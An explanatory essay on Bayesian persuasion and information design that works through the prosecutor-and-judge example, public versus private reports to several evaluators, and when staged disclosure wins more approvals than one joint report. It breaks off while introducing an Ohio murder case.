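# Persuading several evaluators: staged disclosure compared with one joint report

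## How can a party persuade by choosing what to reveal?

A party that needs someone else's approval often supplies the evidence for it. A drug maker designs the trials that a medicines agency later reviews. A prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order before a judge hears the case. An AI developer tests its own models before regulators and outside auditors examine them. Economists study such situations as Bayesian persuasion, or information design, in which one party influences another's decision by choosing what the other learns, without paying, threatening or lying.

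The sender is the party that controls the evidence and wants approval. An evaluator, called a "receiver" in the economics papers, decides on that evidence. A sender often faces several evaluators with related questions and different standards. Google, for example, settled with the French competition authority over its display-advertising business in June 2021. The British authority opened an investigation into the same market in May 2022, and the US Department of Justice and the European Commission brought cases in 2023. *Persuasion with Multiple Actions* (Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2024) cites this sequence because evidence that a company produces for one regulator becomes available to the regulators who decide later. The sender can put everything into one public report, after which all the evaluators decide (a joint report), or release information in steps and let an evaluator decide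 after each step (staged reports). The choice can change how many approvals the sender wins, even when every evaluator reasons correctly. What a sender can achieve with a single evaluator helps explain why.

### A prosecutor and a judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the article that began this literature, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she counts the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Before any investigation both of them put the probability of guilt at 0.3. This is the prior. When evidence comes in, the judge revises her belief by Bayes's rule: her new probability of guilt, the posterior, is the share of guilty defendants among all the defendants who would have produced that evidence. She convicts if the posterior is at least 0.5, which is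 her threshold. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model has her convict. The prosecutor could make the evidence a hair stronger and remove the tie.)

The threshold depends on how much worse the evaluator thinks one kind of mistake is than the other. A judge who thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict only if she put the probability of guilt at 0.9 or above.

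The prosecutor does not know whether the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. He must by law report the full outcome of the investigation. If he investigates nothing, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts all the guilty defendants and no one else, which is 30 defendants in 100.

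He can do twice as well with a worse investigation. Suppose he picks a test that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also returns "guilty" for three innocent defendants in seven. Out of 100 cases the results fall like this:

| | Test returns "guilty" | Test returns "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

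Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the posterior after that result is 0.5 and the judge convicts all 60. She does so knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to maximise convictions.

Knowing the scheme does not protect the judge, because her reasoning contains no error. She has already allowed for false alarms, and the odds of guilt really are even when the test points to guilt. The evidence is genuine, but only the prosecutor gains from it. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With this one, she convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70. A perfect investigation would make her right every time.

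The judge would do better if she could commit in advance to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, since the prosecutor would then have to run the perfect investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow note this possibility, but the judge in their model cannot commit. She decides after seeing the result, and once that result is "guilty", acquitting is no better for her than convicting.

Sixty convictions is also the maximum. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at most 30 innocent defendants can be convicted along with the 30 guilty ones. The best test reaches this maximum for two reasons. It never clears a guilty defendant, so the judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence. It also leaves her exactly at her threshold when she convicts. If she were more confident of guilt, the prosecutor could have included a few more innocent defendants in the convicted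 group.

### From averages to the best test

Evidence cannot, on average, shift a correct reasoner's belief in either direction. If the judge expected the investigation to leave her more convinced of guilt, she would have reason to be more convinced already. So her possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. In the example, her posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

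Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a test that produces it. In that test, the chance of a result in a given state equals the posterior on that state after the result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior on that state. For a "guilty" result when the defendant is innocent, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7, the false-alarm rate in the table. The sender can therefore choose whichever such posteriors he wants and work back to the test, without searching through every possible investigation.

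The model still applies if even the prosecutor's best test falls short of certainty. We can redefine "guilty" to mean whatever the most informative available investigation would have shown. The prosecutor then only has to be able to make that investigation's results less precise.

A graph can show which test is best for the prosecutor. The horizontal axis is the judge's belief, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, which is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. A test with two results splits the prior into two posteriors, one on each side of it. If a straight line joins the payoffs at these posteriors, its height at the prior is the prosecutor's expected payoff, because the averaging rule fixes the weights on the two ends. For the perfect investigation, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and has height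 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) is steeper and has height 0.6 there. No line between two points on the payoff graph is higher at the prior, so the best test produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5.

Doing this for every prior traces out the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the step. For a prior p, it equals 2p up to 0.5 and 1 from there on. Economists call finding this curve concavification, and its height at the prior is the most the sender can get from any test. The gap between the curve and the step is the gain from persuasion. It is zero at priors of 0.5 or more, where, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also points out, the judge already convicts and no test can do better than revealing nothing. For any threshold t above the prior, the line runs from (0, 0) to (t, 1), and the best approval rate is p/t. The judge with a threshold of 0.9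 would convict at most one defendant in three.

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency worried that the way the US negotiated might reveal facts about its arsenal.

Deliberately blurred tests help the sender because the evaluator's decision is all or nothing. Revealing nothing is best if the sender's payoff curve is concave throughout, and revealing everything is best if it is convex throughout. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who funds a study for a politician choosing a policy on a sliding scale. The lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how closely his wishes match the public interest. When the evaluator instead has a threshold, bad news does the sender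 no harm if she was going to refuse anyway, and good news helps only up to the point where she says yes.

### What the sender may say, and what he must

The prosecutor can persuade the judge this way only because he must report what the investigation finds. In 40 cases out of 100 the test clears the defendant, and the prosecutor would gain by reporting guilt instead. If he could do that, the judge would know it, and a report of guilt would no longer sway her. How much a sender can achieve therefore depends on the rules that govern his reports, and the literature studies three sets of rules.

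Under commitment, the sender fixes in advance which tests he will run and reports every result. The 60 per cent figure comes from this setting.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed voluntary disclosure of verifiable evidence in 1981. In this setting, the sender already knows the facts and can withhold evidence but not forge it. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a prosecutor who knows which ones and can prove it will do so. In the other 70 cases, the judge infers from his silence that he has no incriminating evidence and acquits, so the conviction rate is 30 per cent.

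The weakest rules let the prosecutor make claims that nobody can check, known as "cheap talk", which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled in 1982. He would call every defendant guilty, so the judge learns nothing from what he says. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, confirm that the judge then ignores him and always acquits.

So the duty to report helps the party that is under it, contrary to the usual intuition about disclosure rules. In general, a sender does at least as well under commitment as under any other rules of communication. The prosecutor does better than he would with a perfect investigation because his test has built-in false alarms, and commitment makes its results believable even though the false alarms are known. Kamenica and Lin also consider a prosecutor who can commit but is legally barred from using tests with random error.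 His best choice is the perfect investigation, and his conviction rate falls back to 30 per cent.

Much ordinary regulation approximates commitment, even though it sounds like a demanding assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Since it is in the prosecutor's interest to present the unfavourable evidence, he ends up disclosing both kinds. Their clearest example is medicine as it stood in 2011. Major biomedical journals would consider a randomised trial only if its organisers had publicly registered it before enrolling the first patient, and drug companies had to submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. Departing from the design made the study invalid. The maker of some other product could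 similarly publish a test protocol before testing begins and be required to report all the results. Such rules prevent the sender from hiding what he found, but he can still choose a convenient test.

The duty can be slightly weaker than full reporting. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the sender chooses his test in public, sees the result in private and may withhold it but not falsify it. The judge knows which test he ran, so she can treat silence as a result unfavorable to him. But she must also know how much testing he did. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who runs a test several times and reveals only the most favorable result. If the prosecutor secretly ran his test twice, with independent errors, and reported only the better result for his case, a "guilty" report would leave the probability of guilt at about 0.39, and a judge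 who suspected this would acquit.

The other strong assumption concerns the evaluator, who has to apply Bayes's rule without mistakes; real ones may not.

### Why stages gain nothing against one decision

Suppose the prosecutor splits his report into two parts. He presents some evidence, sees how the judge's belief changes, and chooses the next test accordingly. This flexibility seems like it should help him, since he could stop if the judge is leaning his way and continue if not.

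The prosecutor gains nothing by revealing evidence in stages. The judge rules once, at the end, so only her final belief matters for the ruling. However many steps the evidence takes, and however the later tests depend on the earlier results, her possible final beliefs still average to 0.3. The prosecutor could have produced the same spread of final beliefs with a single test at the start. Kamenica states more generally that timing does not matter against a single evaluator when the state of the world and the set of available decisions are fixed and there is no cost to waiting.

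Suppose the first report moves the judge's belief to 0.2 or 0.4, with equal chances. The prosecutor can then achieve a conviction rate of at most 40 per cent from 0.2 and 80 per cent from 0.4. The average is 60 per cent, the same as with the single test. A poorly chosen first report can lower that average. If it moves her belief to 0.7 with probability one third and to 0.1 otherwise, she convicts for certain in the first case, but he can get only 20 per cent in the second, and his total drops to about 47 per cent. He does worse because 0.7 is higher than the belief she needs to convict. Splitting can never raise the average above 60 per cent, because the curve of best payoffs is concave, and the average height of a concave curve over several points is never more than its height at their average.

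The prosecutor also doesn't want to keep investigating after the best single test. A defendant whom the test has cleared is certainly innocent, and no further evidence will change that. A judge who puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 will convict, and more evidence could only lead her to acquit.

Kamenica lists exceptions to the result that arise even with one evaluator. Timing matters if the facts change over time, if earlier choices limit later ones, or if the two sides disagree about when to act. In one of the models he reviews, a firm wants an employee to keep working towards a promotion whose requirements she does not know. The promise of information keeps her working, and the effort she has already made makes her more willing to continue.

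With those cases set aside, any advantage from staging has to come from having more than one decision. Khantadze and colleagues therefore change the courtroom example to include two judges and two defendants accused of different crimes, where evidence that one defendant is guilty makes the other's guilt less likely. The prosecutor can publish one report, let the first judge rule, and only then publish the next. The first ruling stands even if the later evidence would have changed it. The two judges can therefore rule on different evidence even though every report was public, which cannot happen with one judge who rules once.

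## What can one public report achieve when several evaluators read it?

The courtroom with two judges is a special case of a model that Khantadze and colleagues published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. The model has any number of evaluators, each with her own yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular defendant is guilty or a particular product is acceptable. The answers may be correlated in any way, and everyone starts from the same prior about all of them. Each evaluator acts on her posterior about her own question and does not care what the others decide. Members of a voting committee do care, so they need a separate treatment. The sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each evaluator, so if every approval is worth the same to him, he wants the highest expected number of approvals.

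The test behind a joint report may provide information about all the questions at once. The same evaluator may also make all the decisions that follow. For example, the model covers a hiring committee that judges several candidates, as long as the committee learns nothing between decisions except what the sender reveals.

### The private-report benchmark

If the sender could give each evaluator a report that nobody else would see, he would face a separate one-judge problem for each evaluator, and his best expected payoff in each would be the height of the concave curve at that evaluator's prior. The sum of these heights is the private-report benchmark, which economists call the "first-best" payoff. When evaluators can only approve or refuse, and each has a prior p below her threshold t, the benchmark is the sum of their ratios p/t. For two evaluators with priors of 0.5 and thresholds of 0.8,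 it is 0.625 + 0.625 = 1.25 expected approvals.

Public reports can never exceed this number, whether the sender issues them in one step or several, because the averaging rule limits what he can get from each evaluator, whatever he publishes.

A joint report may fall short of the benchmark because evidence meant for one evaluator also changes what another believes when their questions are correlated. Khantadze and colleagues call this information leakage. If the two priors are equal and a test depends only on the answer to the first evaluator's question, the second belief changes by the change in the first belief times the correlation. With a correlation of −0.4, a result that raises the first belief from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the second from 0.5 to 0.38. Even with unequal priors, such a test never moves the second belief further than the first.

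Senders accept leakage because private reports are often impractical. In *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, Xu (2019) points out that there may be too many people to write to separately, that they may share what they receive, and that telling them different things can seem unfair.

### Three pairs of evaluators

Khantadze and colleagues work through three examples with two evaluators each. Every prior is 0.5, and the sender counts approvals.

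In the first example, the two answers are always opposite, and both thresholds are 0.8. For instance, a pesticide either lasts or breaks down quickly. A farm agency will approve it only if it lasts, and a water agency only if it breaks down. The two agencies' beliefs add up to 1 after any public report, so they cannot both reach 0.8, and the sender can never win more than one approval. He always wins exactly one if he publishes the plain truth, or a vaguer report that leaves one agency at 0.8 and the other at 0.2.

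With private reports he could get at most 1.25 approvals per pesticide on average. He would give each agency a test that always passes a pesticide of the kind it wants and also passes one in four of the other kind. Over 100 pesticides, this would produce 100 correct approvals and 25 mistaken ones. If he published the same two results side by side, both tests would show a pass in 25 cases. Each agency would then know that one of the passes was false but not which, so both would go back to a belief of 0.5 and refuse. In the other 75 cases the failed test would reveal the pesticide's kind, and one agency would approve. He would end up with 75 approvals, fewer than the 100 he would get by simply revealing each pesticide's kind.

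The second example has identical answers and thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, as when two countries' agencies review the same medicine and one is stricter. After a public report both agencies hold the same belief. The sender gets no approvals if that belief is below 0.6, one if it is at least 0.6 but below 0.8, and two if it is 0.8 or higher. On the graph of payoffs against beliefs, the line from (0, 0) to (0.6, 1) has height 0.833 at the prior, and the line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 2) has height 1.25. The sender therefore writes the report for the strict agency, and both approve with probability 5/8. He loses nothing on the strict agency, but the lenient one would have approved with probability 5/6 on weaker evidence, which accounts for the whole gap between 1.25 and the benchmark of 1.458.

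The loss can also fall on the strict evaluator. If the prior were 0.2 and the thresholds 0.3 and 0.9, the sender would do best to aim the report at the lenient evaluator and forgo the strict one's approval. Expected approvals would then be 0.667, compared with a benchmark of 0.889.

In the third example, the thresholds are again 0.6 and 0.8, but the answers are independent. The sender can put two unrelated test results in one document. Each result affects only one reader, so the sender gets the full 1.458.

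| Relation between the answers | Thresholds | Private-report benchmark | Best joint report | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Identical | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.458 | 1.25 | 0.208 |
| Independent | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.458 | 1.458 | 0 |

Staged reports can help only where the last column is above zero.

### How much correlation it takes

Most real questions are neither identical nor opposite nor independent. For two evaluators with the same threshold t, both with priors below it, Khantadze and colleagues give an exact condition. Write HH for the prior probability that both products are acceptable, HL that only the first is, LH that only the second is, and LL that neither is, and number the products so that the first has the higher prior. The joint report reaches the benchmark if and only if at least one of these inequalities holds:

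- HH ≥ LH × (2t − 1)/(1 − t)
- HL + LH ≤ LL × t/(1 − t) + 2 × HH × (1 − t)/(2t − 1)

For thresholds of 0.5 or less, the first inequality always holds, so the sender loses nothing by making the report public. For higher thresholds, both inequalities fail when the correlation is negative enough.

The proof amounts to bookkeeping. To reach the benchmark, the report must leave each evaluator where the prosecutor's best test left the judge, either certain that her product is unacceptable or exactly at her threshold. With priors of 0.5 and thresholds of 0.8, the second inequality holds as long as the correlation is at least −0.4. At that value, 200 cases divide as follows:

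| Published result | Both acceptable | Only first | Only second | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Approve first only | 0 | 60 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| Approve second only | 0 | 0 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 200 |

After "approve both", each evaluator's product is acceptable in 40 of 50 cases, or 80 per cent. After "approve first only", the first product is acceptable in 60 of 75 cases, also 80 per cent. The sender gets 250 approvals in 200 cases, or 1.25 per case, the same as he would get with private reports.

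Every case already wins at least one approval, so he can gain more only from cases that win two. For both evaluators to be 80 per cent sure, both products must be acceptable in at least 60 per cent of those cases, and it becomes rarer for both to be acceptable as the correlation becomes more negative. Below −0.4, his best payoff falls linearly, to 1.125 at a correlation of −0.7 and to 1 at −1.

A higher threshold does not always make the problem worse. With the same priors, the shortfall begins at a correlation of about −0.47 for thresholds of 0.6, −0.31 for 0.7 and −0.64 for 0.9. An evaluator who wants near-certainty has to see nearly the whole truth even in private, so the sender loses little by publishing it. If both evaluators need only slightly better than even odds, a single report can satisfy both fairly often, even when the answers to their questions are negatively correlated.

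A joint report can fall short when the correlation is negative enough or positive enough. The main text of the article says this happens only with enough negative correlation, but the appendix proves that only for equal thresholds. In the medicine example, the answers are identical and the sender still loses. With priors of 0.5 and thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the same calculation gives a shortfall when the correlation is below about −0.27 or above 0.5.

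The upper limit comes from the cases that win two approvals. The strict evaluator's product must be acceptable in 80 per cent of them and the lenient evaluator's in only 60 per cent, so the strict evaluator's product must be the only acceptable one in at least a fifth of them, or at least one case for every three in which both products are acceptable. When the correlation is above 0.5, there are too few such cases. Two agencies that review the same product will usually have positively correlated questions, so differing standards are probably the more common reason for a regulated company to lose something by publishing a single report.

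These calculations are manageable for two evaluators, but with many, even finding the best joint report is hard. Xu cites a proof by Dughmi and Xu that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, even when the sender's payoff is just the number of approvals. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in general. Xu also found a fast method that works for any number of evaluators when the number of possible states of the world is fixed. In the model here, that number can double with each added question, so a company facing dozens of evaluators may well do worse than the theoretical best.

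### Between public and private

A company might send one file to American agencies and another to European ones, while an outside auditor reads both. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, study such arrangements, in which a sender has several channels and each evaluator sees some of them. How well the sender can do depends on whether one evaluator sees every channel that another sees. The auditor does, so the sender cannot tell an agency anything without the auditor learning it too. If there is no such pair, the sender can do as well as with fully private reports, whatever the priors and payoffs, even if every channel has several readers.

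The sender can reach each evaluator privately by encrypting his reports. Suppose there are three channels, A, B and C, and three evaluators who see A and B, B and C, and A and C. To reach only the first evaluator, the sender scrambles a message with a random key, then posts the scrambled text on A and the key on B. Each of the other two evaluators sees only one of these, which looks like noise without the other. Four channels are enough to write privately to six evaluators, and ten are enough for 252. The theorem is sound, but regulators would have to accept official reports that most of their readers cannot understand, and the scheme fails if they share what they see or if any of them can insist on a readable report.

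More sharing among evaluators does not always hurt the sender. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, consider a software company with nine potential clients. Each client starts with a prior of 1/3 that the product is good and adopts it if that probability reaches at least 50 per cent. The company succeeds if five or more adopt, which happens with probability 14/15 under private reports and 2/3 under a public report. If eight of the clients form pairs and share their reports within each pair, the probability is 8/9. If all nine sit in a circle and each sees both neighbours' reports, it returns to 14/15, because no client sees everything that another sees.

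The company does worse with a public report here because it needs a critical mass of clients. If it cared only about how many clients adopted, public and private reports would do equally well, with six adoptions on average, because all the clients face the same question and have the same threshold. Private reports let the company spread its false recommendations so that, when the product is bad, it usually convinces exactly five clients and wastes no false recommendations.

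What the sender can achieve also depends on whom he can reach directly. Galperti and Perego (2025), in *Games with information constraints*, model a network in which only some people receive information at first and then pass it along to others. Adding a link gives somebody more information, which limits the sender. But the link can also give him a second route to the same person, allowing him to reach her more privately, and this gain may outweigh the loss.

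All these models assume that the sender knows who will see what. In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024) ask what happens if a private message leaks. In their example, a seller advertises one product to three buyers. The first will follow his recommendation even if he always recommends a bad product. The second will follow it only if he recommends a bad product at most half as often as a good one, and the third only if he does so at most a thousandth as often. Under the best private plan, the seller recommends a good product to everybody. When the product is bad, his expected profit is still about 0.9 (each sale brings in 1, less production costs). But the third buyer is then almost always told not to buy, which nobody is told about a good product. If she shows that message to the others, they know the product is bad, and the expected profit drops to about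 0.002.

The seller can protect himself by making negative messages less revealing, so that one leaked message no longer proves the product is bad. He advises each buyer against a good product half the time, at random, and recommends a bad one only a quarter as often as before. His expected profit from a bad product is then about 0.22, whichever single message leaks, but he also turns away half the buyers when the product is good.

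The sender loses more by protecting against leaks as the number of possible leaks grows. If each additional approval is worth no more to him than the one before, as when he counts approvals, his worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of leaks. If each is worth more than the last, the loss can double with every leak until he does no better than with a public report. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that everyone asks the same question, so information leaking between different questions would be a further difficulty.

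The seller has a cheaper option if he expects one randomly chosen buyer to broadcast her message. Under the original private plan, he would still keep at least a third of his profit from a bad product. He keeps about two thirds if he instead always advises the third buyer against buying, because her message then carries no information and broadcasting it does no harm. He gives her up as a customer, but he could almost never have sold her a bad product anyway.

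## When do staged reports win more approvals than a joint one?

The central theorem of Khantadze and colleagues is that the best staged procedure gives the sender strictly more than the best joint report if and only if the joint report falls short of the private-report benchmark. Staging then recovers at least part of what the sender loses by reporting publicly.

In a staged procedure, the sender fixes the order of the evaluators at the start but may choose later tests after seeing earlier results. Each evaluator decides once, based on everything the sender has published by then.

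Staging is never worse for the sender than a joint report, because he can publish the whole joint report at the first stage and nothing afterwards. Every evaluator then decides on the same evidence, only on a different date, and delay does not affect payoffs in the model. Staging also cannot beat the benchmark, so it adds nothing when the joint report already reaches it. This proves half the theorem. For the other half, Khantadze and colleagues have to show that staging lets the sender improve on any joint report that falls short of the benchmark.

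### Repairing a joint report

If the total falls short, at least one evaluator must be giving the sender less than she would after the best private report. Khantadze and colleagues choose such an evaluator and change only what she knows when she decides. The other evaluators' decisions stay the same, so any gain from her raises the total.

The best private report would leave an evaluator either certain that the product is unacceptable or exactly at her threshold. A joint report can tell her too little, leaving her between those two beliefs, so she refuses. This happens with the medicine that has a prior of 0.2 and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9. Of 90 such medicines, 18 are good. The sender's best joint report passes all 18 and also 42 bad ones, so each of these 60 has a 0.3 probability of being good. The lenient agency approves all 60, but the strict agency approves none because 0.3 is below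 its threshold of 0.9.

The sender can do better by moving the strict agency to the end and giving it more evidence. After the lenient agency approves its 60 medicines, the sender runs a further test on them, which the 18 good ones and 2 of the bad ones pass. A medicine that passes has a probability of 18/20, or 0.9, of being good, so the strict agency approves all 20. The sender now has 80 approvals instead of 60. The 40 medicines that fail are all bad, but their earlier approvals still count because the lenient agency has already decided.

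A joint report can also reveal too much, leaving an evaluator more confident than she needs to be to approve. For example, when the prior is 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8, the lenient agency approves at a belief of 0.8, although 0.6 would have been enough.

Here the sender moves the lenient agency to the front and shows it a coarser version of the report, which economists call a garbling. He takes some of the medicines that the original report would fail and passes them along with the rest, until the probability after a pass has dropped to 0.6. When the lenient agency has decided, he publishes the original report. Over 240 medicines the results are:

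| Published results | Good | Bad | Total | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then pass | 120 | 30 | 150 | Both agencies |
| Pass, then fail | 0 | 50 | 50 | Lenient agency only |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 240 | |

The lenient agency approves 200 medicines and the strict agency 150, compared with 150 each under the joint report. The strict agency decides as it did before because it has read the original, and the coarse version, which the sender made by blurring the original, tells it nothing new. The timing is essential because if the sender published both versions at once, the lenient agency would read the original too and go back to approving 150.

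A suitable coarse version always exists. When an evaluator is told too much, in some cases her belief lands at or below the lower of the two beliefs the sender wants, and in the rest it lands at or above the higher one. By mixing cases from these two groups in the right proportions, the sender can pull both beliefs inward to exactly where he wants them.

The remaining case is an evaluator who would approve on the prior alone. Suppose a third agency, with a threshold of 0.4, were reviewing the same 240 medicines. It would approve all of them if it heard nothing, but the joint report shows that 90 are bad, so the sender loses those approvals. He should ask this agency to decide before he publishes anything.

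Each repair puts a particular evaluator first or last, so the theorem guarantees only that some order helps. If a statute or a court calendar imposes a different order, the sender may gain nothing from staging his reports. With the strict agency first, for example, he wins no more approvals for the 240 medicines than he would with the joint report.

### The gains in the three examples

When the two agencies' answers are identical, as with these medicines, the first report persuades the lenient agency with probability 5/6. If it does, the second report raises the shared belief from 0.6 to 0.8 with probability 3/4, so the strict agency approves with probability 5/6 × 3/4 = 5/8. Staging therefore eliminates the whole shortfall, winning 5/6 + 5/8 ≈ 1.458 approvals per medicine on average, compared with 1.25 for the joint report.

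The pesticide case is harder because the two agencies want opposite answers. Of 160 pesticides, 80 last and 80 break down quickly, and to approve a pesticide, each agency needs to be 80 per cent sure of the answer it wants. A joint report earns at most one approval per pesticide, or 160 in all.

One improvement is to use an imprecise test for the farm agency and then, for the water agency, publish exactly which pesticides last. The first test passes the 80 lasting pesticides and 20 of the others, so the farm agency approves 100. The water agency then approves the 80 that break down, for a total of 180 approvals.

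The sender can do slightly better by blurring the second report too. After the first test, everyone knows that the 60 failed pesticides break down, and the water agency approves them. Among the 100 that the farm agency has approved, 20 break down. If a second test picks out these 20 together with 5 lasting pesticides, the water agency is 80 per cent sure that each of the 25 breaks down, so it approves them all. The total is 185 approvals, or 3/8 + 5/8 × 1.25 = 1.156 per pesticide. Khantadze and colleagues prove that no procedure with a fixed order does better.

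In 25 of the 160 cases, the farm agency approves a pesticide because it probably lasts, and the water agency approves it because it probably doesn't. The farm agency decides when the probability that the pesticide lasts is 0.8, and the second report lowers that probability to 0.2 before the water agency decides. No joint report could lead the agencies to approve for these opposite reasons. Both agencies reason correctly, and every published result is genuine.

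Private reports would have won 200 approvals, 15 more than the staged reports, with all 15 coming from the water agency. When a pesticide fails the first test, the water agency becomes certain that the pesticide breaks down, although it would have given its approval at 80 per cent certainty. The sender cannot avoid making the water agency more certain than necessary while giving the farm agency the report that best serves the sender.

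If the answers are independent, the joint report has no shortfall to recover, and staging changes nothing.

| Relation between the answers | Prior | Thresholds | Best joint report | Best staged reports | Private-report benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.458 | 1.458 |
| Identical | 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Opposite | 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 1.156 | 1.25 |
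| Independent | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.458 | 1.458 | 1.458 |

For intermediate correlations, staging starts to help exactly where the joint report starts to fall short. The gain can never exceed the shortfall, so it is tiny just past that point. Even at a correlation of −0.7, with two evaluators who have priors of 0.5 and thresholds of 0.8, staging wins the sender at most an eighth of an approval more per product.

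### Working backwards

When all the evaluators' answers depend on a single unknown fact, the sender can find his best staged payoff by drawing concave curves, starting from the last decision. Let x be the shared belief, and let f1(x) and f2(x) be what the sender gets from each evaluator if she decides at that belief. Write "cav" for the lowest concave curve on or above a graph. With two evaluators, his best payoffs are:

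- joint report: cav(f1 + f2)
- staged reports, with evaluator 1 deciding first: cav(f1 + cav f2)
- private reports: cav f1 + cav f2

To derive the middle formula, suppose the first report has left the shared belief at some value. Evaluator 1 decides immediately, which is worth f1 to the sender. The most he can then get from evaluator 2 is the height of her concave curve at that belief. Each possible result of the first report is therefore worth the sum of these two values to him. Choosing the best first report is a one-evaluator problem with that sum as the payoff graph, so he draws the concave curve of the sum. With three evaluators, the formula becomes cav(f1 + cav(f2 + cav f3)), and the sender compares the possible orders.

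For the medicine with a prior of 0.5, when x is below 0.6, the sum is x/0.8 because only the strict agency can still be persuaded to approve. At x = 0.6, the lenient agency approves, so the sum jumps to 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. The line from (0, 0) to (0.6, 1.75) has height 1.458 at the prior.

For the pesticide, let x be the probability that it breaks down. The farm agency approves if x is at most 0.2, and at x = 0.2 the sum is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. At x = 1 only the water agency approves, so the sum is 1. The line joining these two points has height 1.156 at x = 0.5, which confirms that the best first report leaves the farm agency either 80 per cent sure that the pesticide does not break down or certain that it does.

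### What the theorem takes for granted

The result depends on six assumptions:

- The sender is bound by commitment, as the prosecutor was, but he doesn't have to commit to the second test at the start. Once the first decision is final, the test that suits him best is the one he would have planned anyway.
- Every report is public, and each evaluator has read all the earlier ones.
- Decisions are final. In the table of 240 medicines, the second report proves that 50 of the lenient agency's approvals were wrong, and those 50 are the sender's entire gain over the joint report.
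- Payoffs add up. What one approval is worth to the sender does not depend on the others, and no evaluator cares what the others decide. Otherwise, a change that wins over one evaluator might do harm elsewhere.
- Each question has two possible answers, so a single number describes an evaluator's belief about it.
- The evaluators learn nothing except what the sender reveals. If a medicine goes on sale in one country before another country's agency has ruled, doctors' reports of side effects would break this assumption.

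The sender does not always need full commitment. In the single-evaluator model of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, he may get his full payoff even if there is some chance that he has no test to run, but only if the evaluator responds to silence with the decision the sender likes least. A sceptical regulator who refuses approval by default meets that condition.

Staged reports can also beat a joint one when the question has more than two answers, such as whether a medicine is effective, useless or harmful. Khantadze and colleagues show that this holds if all the evaluators would approve in the same states of the world, none would approve on the prior, and any evidence that satisfies a stricter evaluator more than satisfies a more lenient one. For questions with two answers, the theorem covers any set of actions, not just approval and refusal, and the sender's payoff may depend on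 the truth as well as on what the evaluator does.

Staged reports can win more approvals even when the evaluators make no mistakes in reasoning. Such mistakes would give the sender a separate reason to use stages, even with a single evaluator. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the evaluator has a bias that keeps her belief close to the prior after any one report. A single report therefore cannot lead her to a decision that requires a more extreme belief, but the sender can do so by repeating the information. Under mild conditions, he also gains from repetition in the prosecutor's problem. The agencies in the examples above have no such bias. Each interprets the evidence it has correctly, and the sender gains only because they decide at different times.

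### One killing and two accounts of it

Khantadze and colleagues take an example from a murder case in Ohio. In May 1984 John David Stumpf and Clyde Daniel Wesley robbed the home of Norman and Mary Jane Stout. Stumpf shot Mr Stout, who survived. One of the robbers then killed Mrs Stout with four shots from the same gun. If Stumpf fired those shots, Wesley did not, so the questions of whether Stumpf killed her and whether Wesley did had opposite answers, as with the pesticide agencies.

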